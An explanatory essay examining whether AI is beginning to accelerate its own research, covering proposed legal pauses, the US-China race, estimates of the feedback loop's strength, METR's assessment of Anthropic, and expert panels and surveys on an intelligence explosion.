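The US government has treated slowing AI development as a danger. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Later that month, the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

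Some people also doubt whether the companies want the rules they ask for. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has nearly the opposite worry, though both men could be right about different companies. He thinks large developers will get the strict rules they want, write them to suit themselves and shut out smaller competitors, while nobody oversees the regulator.

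### What a legal speed limit would do

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait.

A rule of this kind acts directly on the generation time. If a training run takes three months, a 14-day wait makes each round of the loop about 15% longer, while a 90-day wait doubles it. The effect of doubling it is larger than it sounds, as the earlier example with three-month rounds shows when the rounds take six months instead:

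| Months since full automation | Three-month rounds | Six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 24 | about 110 times | 24 times |
| 30 | about 2,000 times | about 90 times |

Progress still accelerates with the longer rounds, so the law would delay an explosion but not prevent it. The real effect might also be smaller, because developers could keep improving the tools around older models while they waited, and somebody would have to decide which research counted as safety research. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but worries that companies could satisfy rules on risk reports and testing without becoming much safer.

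OpenAI's proposal goes further in one respect, because it would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If every developer accepted a fixed limit, AI++ would never arrive, however strong the feedback loop was. But OpenAI wants the limits to rise as safety methods improve, and it calls building smarter AI "imperative".

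### Would China simply overtake?

Bessent's argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep their current pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and Chinese developers move quickly partly because they are behind. They can train on the outputs of American models (a method called distillation), copy techniques that others have already tested, and buy training material after its price has fallen.

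ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, cuts the lead by about half. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

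Giving up computing power would also shorten American companies' lead less than it seems, because each equal step in capability requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If it adds 13 months to their lead, each doubling adds a little over three, so giving up half their computing power would shorten the lead by about three months.

This is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown would let China win, but it doesn't show that the American lead would survive a long slowdown. The estimates of how much distillation helps also rest on little evidence. The lead is smallest in the abilities that matter most for automated AI research. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers are closest to the Americans in programming by AI agents, partly because an agent's actions remain visible even when a company hides the agent's reasoning.

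Agreement between the two countries would avoid much of this problem. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes a slowdown that each side could verify and that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Nothing agreed in 2026 comes close to this proposal. The group told Axios that it thinks the slowdown is worth recommending even to an audience that probably won't listen.

### Slowdowns that nobody chooses

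The philosophers Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti predicted a different kind of slowdown in *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (2012). They found none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI compelling, but doubted that it would lead to a singularity. They thought the recent history of neuroscience and AI suggested that progress was slowing as researchers approached human-like intelligence, whereas an intelligence explosion would require it to speed up.

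If they were right, nobody would need to slow AI development deliberately. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against them, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work partly because their systems were becoming capable faster than anyone could secure them. But today's systems are unlike people in many ways, and progress towards *human-like* intelligence could still be slow. As with Floridi's objection, an intelligence explosion would depend less on whether machines are human-like than on whether they can do AI research.

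War could interrupt the process much more abruptly. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply for years, though existing data centres elsewhere could keep running. War can also speed up research. Fermi's reactor was part of the American programme that produced an atomic bomb less than three years later. A government that expected AI to determine who won a war would probably spend more on developing AI.

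Natural disasters have so far been a smaller problem. When a strong earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. A nuclear war or a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19 could do far more damage, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely either is.

The longer the singularity takes to arrive, the more likely such events are to prevent it. Suppose a disaster severe enough to end AI research permanently has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of one within ten years is about 10%. Over three centuries, which Chalmers's cautious timetable would allow, it is about 95%.

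## How strong is the feedback loop now?

Wars and disasters could have three centuries or three years to interrupt an intelligence explosion, depending largely on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Economists have estimated the speedup from published figures, AI companies have reported how much of their research AI does, and in the autumn of 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining one company's internal data. The evidence suggests that AI's contribution is growing quickly, but it doesn't settle whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself.

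### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. Better software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems get more research done, and more research produces better software. They estimate the strength of each link and multiply the three numbers. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

The return to research, r in the growth equation, measures how strongly research improves software. One estimate of r is 1, because software efficiency has been tripling every year and the number of researchers and the number of chips have each, very roughly, tripled every year too.

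Cunningham and colleagues measure the link from software to capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Epoch AI produces the index. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points whenever its training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or 2.72. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as extra compute does, so doubling software efficiency would add 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

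That leaves the link from capability to research, which is how much more research a company gets done with a model that scores one point higher. There is almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculated how strong it would have to be:

1 × (response of research effort to capability) × 6.5 > 1

The response has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive. Doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate roughly doubles research effort. With a return of 1, doubled effort is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if upgrading to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

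The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code, its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

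### How firm are the 9% and the 15%?

The 9% estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. Technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point if spread over 16 points.

Making engineers four times as productive also doesn't make research four times as productive, because research needs chips for experiments as well. If labour has a weight of one-third in research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, then making engineers four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That gain works out to 3% per point.

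But the 15% could be too high as well. It depends on the estimate that software efficiency triples every year, which covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates that cover the whole process of building a model, and these lower the threshold:

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
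| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right and the engineers did not exaggerate, the loop has already passed the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this spending out because they think it is still a small part of the total.

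The 9% is also an average, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. If the first 8 of the 16 points had made research 1.4 times as productive and the last 8 had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the gain per point would have risen from 4% to 14%. The calculation suggests that the loop was on average too weak to sustain itself between February 2025 and the spring of 2026, but it is a poor guide to the loop's strength at any later date.

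### What the companies count

Anthropic has published the most figures. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, up from the low single digits before Claude Code. Engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The share of code written by AI can also overstate the gain. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an AI system adds 400 lines of routine tests, the system has written 80% of the code, but the engineer is doing as much work as before. Amdahl's law also limits how much faster coding can speed up a whole project. If writing code took 20% of a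 project's time and became instantaneous, the project would go only 25% faster, and somebody would still have to check the code.

A second figure comes closer to measuring research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work, describes this share as work that Claude "leads". If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if Claude leads mostly the easy work or takes a long time over it.

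OpenAI has reported a milestone instead of a percentage. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* described the company's plan to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern level, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. The milestone doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

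Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases, according to *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist.

Companies define these figures themselves, which makes them hard to compare. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) found no systematic reporting of how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments or how much of models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. It also found that no system publicly known in October 2026 set its own research agenda or designed its own successor.

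### Long tasks and open questions

METR's time horizon is an independent measure of what AI systems can do. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, which METR estimates by fitting a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

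For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, its horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, is longer than any of them, and METR would have to guess how its success rate changes on longer tasks. The horizon is therefore least informative about the systems that contribute most to AI research.

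Even a reliable horizon would not directly measure the feedback loop. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it is growing fast, but its growth rate is not increasing. The horizon is also a poor guide to tasks where the hard part is deciding what to do.

The evidence on such decisions is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Business Standard describes another Anthropic project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week. AI agents came close to solving the problem over a combined 800 hours, but people had chosen the problem for them.

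Cunningham and colleagues also cite two studies by outside researchers. Si and colleagues (2025) found that people rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with human ones. But Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in carrying out the work and in taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

Four attempts are too few to show how often such projects fail. The clearest successes so far are on problems that somebody has already specified, and even then results vary with the kind of problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

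### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

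The public part of their case relies mostly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, including scores for three models that it had not released. Other ways of analysing the scores give different answers:

| Estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
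| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Ord's correction for one unusually large training run | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

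*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez), includes Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, he argues, so a line drawn through that jump looks steeper than the underlying trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

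METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to Rodriguez, the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This timing suggests that AI caused the acceleration but does not prove it, because METR thinks other causes also played a large role in late 2025.

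Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not translate into an equal gain for the whole company.

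Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms of METR's access allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

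The assessment also bears on a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, which is reached when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its share sale, that it has crossed the twofold threshold, based on the current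 pace and what it expects from its next models.

### Twice as fast without running away

A twofold acceleration sounds like proof that the loop now sustains itself, but a weaker loop could produce it too.

Suppose the three links multiply to 0.5. An improvement from outside the loop, such as one that new chips or new staff make possible, then leads to a further improvement half as large, which leads to another a quarter as large, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If people and chips keep growing at their usual rates, progress eventually settles at twice the speed they would produce without the loop. If they stop growing, progress fades. In general, a loop of strength G below 1 multiplies the pace by 1 ÷ (1 − G):

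| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.29 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| above 1 | keeps accelerating |

Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply a strength of 0.56 if the fourfold gain is right. Their calculation is therefore compatible with METR's finding. A loop too weak to sustain itself could still roughly double the speed of progress.

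But the pace takes time to settle, and a loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through a twofold speed-up on its way to larger ones, so a single measurement of the pace can't distinguish between these cases. Checking whether the pace keeps rising over the next year or two, while staff and chips grow as before, would be more informative. METR thinks this could happen, and Rodriguez reports that it can't rule out a much faster pace within six months.

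The technology writer Ramez Naam considers the loop much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at about 0.1 to 0.2. He expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology, but without a sudden explosion. His estimate is reasonable on the public evidence of that time, because Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a similar answer if AI makes engineers two to four times as productive and their labour has a weight of one-third in research effort.

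Naam's estimate of 0.2 is harder to reconcile with METR's assessment, which came out two months later. A loop of that strength could make progress at most 25% faster. If METR is right that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI has made progress about 80% faster. Naam could still be right if the true pace is nearer 1.4 times what it was and AI caused only about half of that gain. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing so too.

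In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi draws a stronger conclusion than METR did, writing that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way". METR said only that it had seen no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. It added that it wasn't confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times during the investigation. Even a year without bottlenecks wouldn't show that the loop could keep accelerating.

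### Faster at what?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, such as programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Abilities that are harder to test may have improved less. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones in the near term. Such an acceleration in narrow abilities could solve old mathematical puzzles and advance computational chemistry while progress in less orderly fields stayed slow.

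In their model, progress in algorithms can speed up while growth in broad abilities slows down. Suppose that making algorithms 1% better makes further improvements arrive 1.1% faster. Progress in algorithms then accelerates, because 1.1 is above 1. But suppose also that, with each 1% improvement, the benefit that algorithms bring to broad abilities shrinks by 0.2%. For broad abilities the relevant number is 1.1 − 0.2, or 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows down.

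Tests can also fail to capture real progress. Rodriguez notes that scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR's index could therefore overstate or understate the abilities that matter outside AI research.

A narrow acceleration may not last, even within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a change takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network. Some improvements of the first kind have low limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast, however many AI researchers work on it. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from improvements like these, it would end when they run out. If it came from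 better ways of learning, it could continue for much longer. Outsiders cannot tell which, because McCandlish said Anthropic would not share that information.

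## What have expert panels concluded?

Few people can inspect the evidence inside AI companies, so many ask what experts think. Since 2009, several panels and groups of researchers have given collective answers. The first thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, and the latest calls one possible. Strictly speaking, these answers are compatible, because an unlikely event can still be possible.

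### Asilomar, 2009

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs. They were prominent AI researchers and included none of the best-known advocates of the singularity, such as Vinge, Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. In its terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's long-term future.

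The panel split into three groups, covering radical long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, during a moratorium on their own research. The AI researchers did not feel the same urgency. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

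The panel's report described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel's first group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". These are judgments about likelihood, and the report doesn't claim that an explosion would be contradictory, break a law of nature or always be beyond human ability.

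The 2009 *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* also gives no vote, probability or date, so "low likelihood" could mean unlikely within 20 years or unlikely ever, which are very different claims. It mentions a rationale for scientists' comfort but never sets it out, so readers can't tell whether the panel expected diminishing returns or just thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about. A book on the singularity reprinted the report three years later, still in its interim version (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

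The panel still wanted more research. Its members agreed on the value of better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds. Ord's work 17 years later on which feedback loops can rise vertically is a good example of what they asked for.

Panel members presented their deliberations at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009. Ten days later, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which is nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded.

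In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally started to work.

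### The One Hundred Year Study

The 2008–09 panel also led to a study that would commission reports on AI for a century, as Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Peter Stone, a member of that panel, chaired the first report in 2016, which concentrated on how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030. It found no imminent threat to humankind and said, without arguing for this, that superhuman robots of the kind seen in films were probably not possible. The second report, which Michael Littman of Brown University chaired in 2021, focused more on harms that had already appeared, such as disinformation and discrimination. Neither report seriously tested the case for an intelligence explosion, so they add little to the 2009 verdict.

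### The AAAI poll of 2025

AAAI convened another presidential panel in 2024. Its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chose 24 experienced AI researchers. They worked with her from that summer until the following spring, through monthly calls and a one-day meeting. Seven of the members, including Horvitz and Selman, had also served on the 2008–09 panel.

The panel's report covers 17 topics, from hardware to geopolitics, but an intelligence explosion isn't one of them. Its best-known result comes from a survey of the wider AI community. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition.

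This result concerns whether one route to human-level AI is practically possible. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to find a better route within ten years. The result is also weak evidence about the feedback loop, because AI systems might automate AI research before they match people at everything else, and then find the new methods that respondents thought were missing.

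In its chapter on robots and other systems with bodies, the panel wrote that there seemed to be "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance or beyond. Alan Mackworth, who had also served on the 2008–09 panel, led the chapter.

The respondents' doubts may come partly from their view of reasoning. According to AAAI (2025), 62% of those who answered the question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. Later in 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the best-known were language models that reasoned in ordinary text. This is evidence against the respondents' estimate in mathematics, though not necessarily in other fields.

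The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31%, about 147 people, answered those on embodied AI. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people, and those who chose to answer questions about AGI may have had unusually strong views on it.

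News reports made the result sound broader or narrower than it was. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the view to "a panel of hundreds", confusing the panel with the survey. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as one about large language models, but it covered current AI approaches in general.

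It's also hard to say whether the majority has been right so far. Since the survey, much of the improvement in AI has come from training models further after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. Respondents could disagree about whether these methods are more scaling or the new approach that scaling lacked.

### From plateau to rapid acceleration

The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular scientific report on AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the panel could give only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over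 the text.

They asked how AI might develop by 2030 and judged that progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had worked out four scenarios with them:

| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
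| Slows | The work of a useful assistant, including using a computer and the web | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month, with only high-level direction | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though robots mostly lag behind | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

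The fastest scenario combines larger training runs and major discoveries with growing help from AI in developing AI. The first two might be enough without a self-sustaining loop, so even this scenario is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. Bengio and colleagues considered the loop separately and wrote that decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier. But they found the evidence mixed. On one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents beat people when both had two hours, but did worse when the tasks took eight. They wrote that there was "minimal empirical understanding" of feedback loops in automated AI research.

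"Plausible" here means that, in the report's assessment, the evidence did not rule out any of the four scenarios. The report gives no probabilities. It covers only evidence from before December 2025, so it misses most of the measurements of how much AI now speeds up research inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

The wide range may partly reflect who wrote the report. Its contributors included Tom Davidson and Anson Ho, who have studied how an intelligence explosion might work, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will change society gradually, like earlier technologies. All four could accept a range that runs from stagnation to rapid acceleration.

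Agreed wording can hide wide disagreement. Suppose five members of a ten-member panel think an intelligence explosion has a 2% chance of happening by 2030, and the other five think it has a 60% chance. All ten can honestly sign a sentence that calls it "plausible". Their average is 31%, though none of them believes that figure. A reader who sees only the sentence learns neither the average nor the split. The 2009 panel's "overall skepticism" likewise doesn't show what probabilities its members had in mind or how much they disagreed.

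### Twenty-two authors in September 2026

The statement by Chan and colleagues deals most directly with an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Barto, the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and researchers at organisations that study AI policy. They reviewed the literature and wrote an article that ends with recommendations to policymakers. They were not a panel with outside nominations or a vote.

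They concluded that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible. By this they mean that there is a coherent way for it to happen that fits the existing evidence, even after considering the obstacles. This is a claim about practical possibility, but a cautious one, because their evidence on some of the obstacles is thin:

| Obstacle | How Chan and colleagues judge the evidence |
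|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Would not prevent an explosion, but the data are limited and the models simplified |
| Too few chips for experiments | Mixed |
| Too little data | Depends on the field |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | Need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, but the evidence is indirect |
| Long training runs and other slow processes | No direct evidence |

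The obstacles also interact, so favourable evidence on one doesn't settle whether the others can be overcome. The calculation of a tenfold speed-up, for example, leaves out any shortage of chips or data.

Chan and colleagues state that the productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", although newer systems are probably getting close. The threshold comes from Cunningham and colleagues' work on self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues regard such acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion. This requirement is stricter than their main definition of an intelligence explosion, which a temporary speed-up could also meet.

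Both judgments came before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up supports the claim that the gains are growing, but it doesn't show that the company has passed the threshold.

Four of the 22 authors list a company that develops AI among their affiliations. Jakub Pachocki works at OpenAI, Jack Clark at Anthropic and Horvitz at Microsoft, while Korinek divides his time between Anthropic and the University of Virginia. They may know things about current systems that outsiders don't, but their employers benefit if investors believe that AI could soon improve itself. Several of the article's most important figures also come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

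However, the article also recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting, outside audits and limits on how fast capabilities may increase. These measures would go against some of the companies' interests, because they would all cost developers money or delay their work. The affiliations are a good reason to check the evidence independently, but not to dismiss it. Most of the analysis of diminishing returns and chips comes from researchers outside the companies.

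Selection is probably a bigger limitation than money. People sign an article like this because they agree with it, and sceptics such as Thorstad and Naam did not sign. The article shows that some distinguished researchers take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but not how many of their colleagues do.

### What changed after 2009

The biggest change since the 2009 panel has been in the evidence. In 2009, no AI system could do a useful share of AI research, and a runaway process looked remote because researchers were disappointed with the field's pace. By September 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. Researchers could also estimate returns to research and debate whether they were above 1, which a panel in 2009 could hardly have done for automated AI research.

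The definition changed too. Horvitz and Selman described an explosion in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves, and they discussed it alongside predictions of utopia, catastrophe and rebellious robots. Chan and colleagues define an explosion only by the pace of AI progress. Someone could reasonably reject all the ideas the 2009 panel considered and still accept that research might speed up tenfold.

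The panels had some members in common. Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto belonged to the 2008–09 panel and signed the 2026 article. This does not prove that either changed their mind, because the 2009 report doesn't record individual views, and both could still consider an explosion unlikely. Six of the 2026 authors, including Bengio and Hinton, had also worked on the International AI Safety Report as writers or advisers. Because of this overlap, the panels' conclusions are not independent evidence.

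But economists, philosophers and specialists in AI policy have joined the AI researchers, and they bring different knowledge. An economist may know more than a programmer about whether a shortage of one input will hold back everything else. Specialists in AI risk may also be more inclined than other researchers to think the risk is large.

The professional pressures on researchers have changed as well. The 2025 AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety says that AI researchers learned not to speculate about the distant future after several "winters", periods when the field lost credibility because it had promised too much. In 2009, a well-known researcher who predicted an intelligence explosion risked looking foolish, which may have made the first panel more sceptical than the arguments alone justified. Researchers who dismiss an explosion today may look foolish if progress keeps accelerating.

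Some members of the 2009 panel wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", a request that is still only partly met. Chan and colleagues define the term but admit that making their definition precise enough to measure is tricky and needs more work. Until somebody does this, two panels could see the same rise in the pace of research and disagree about whether an explosion had begun.

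## What do surveys and forecasters say?

Surveys can show disagreements that are hidden when a panel agrees on its wording. Since 2012, researchers have asked thousands of AI specialists about an intelligence explosion or the steps that might lead to one. Their answers range from "quite unlikely" to "probably next year", partly because they were asked different questions.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

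In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people, of whom 170 (31%) replied. They published the results as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They told respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

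The median answers were a 10% chance within 2 years and a 75% chance within 30 years. The question is close to Chalmers's extension premise, that machines more intelligent than any human will follow human-level AI within decades, and most respondents thought this likely.

It is much less clear that the respondents expected an explosion, because machines could pull far ahead in thirty years through steady progress, without any feedback loop. The two-year answer, which was only 10%, is a better guide to whether they expected a sudden rise.

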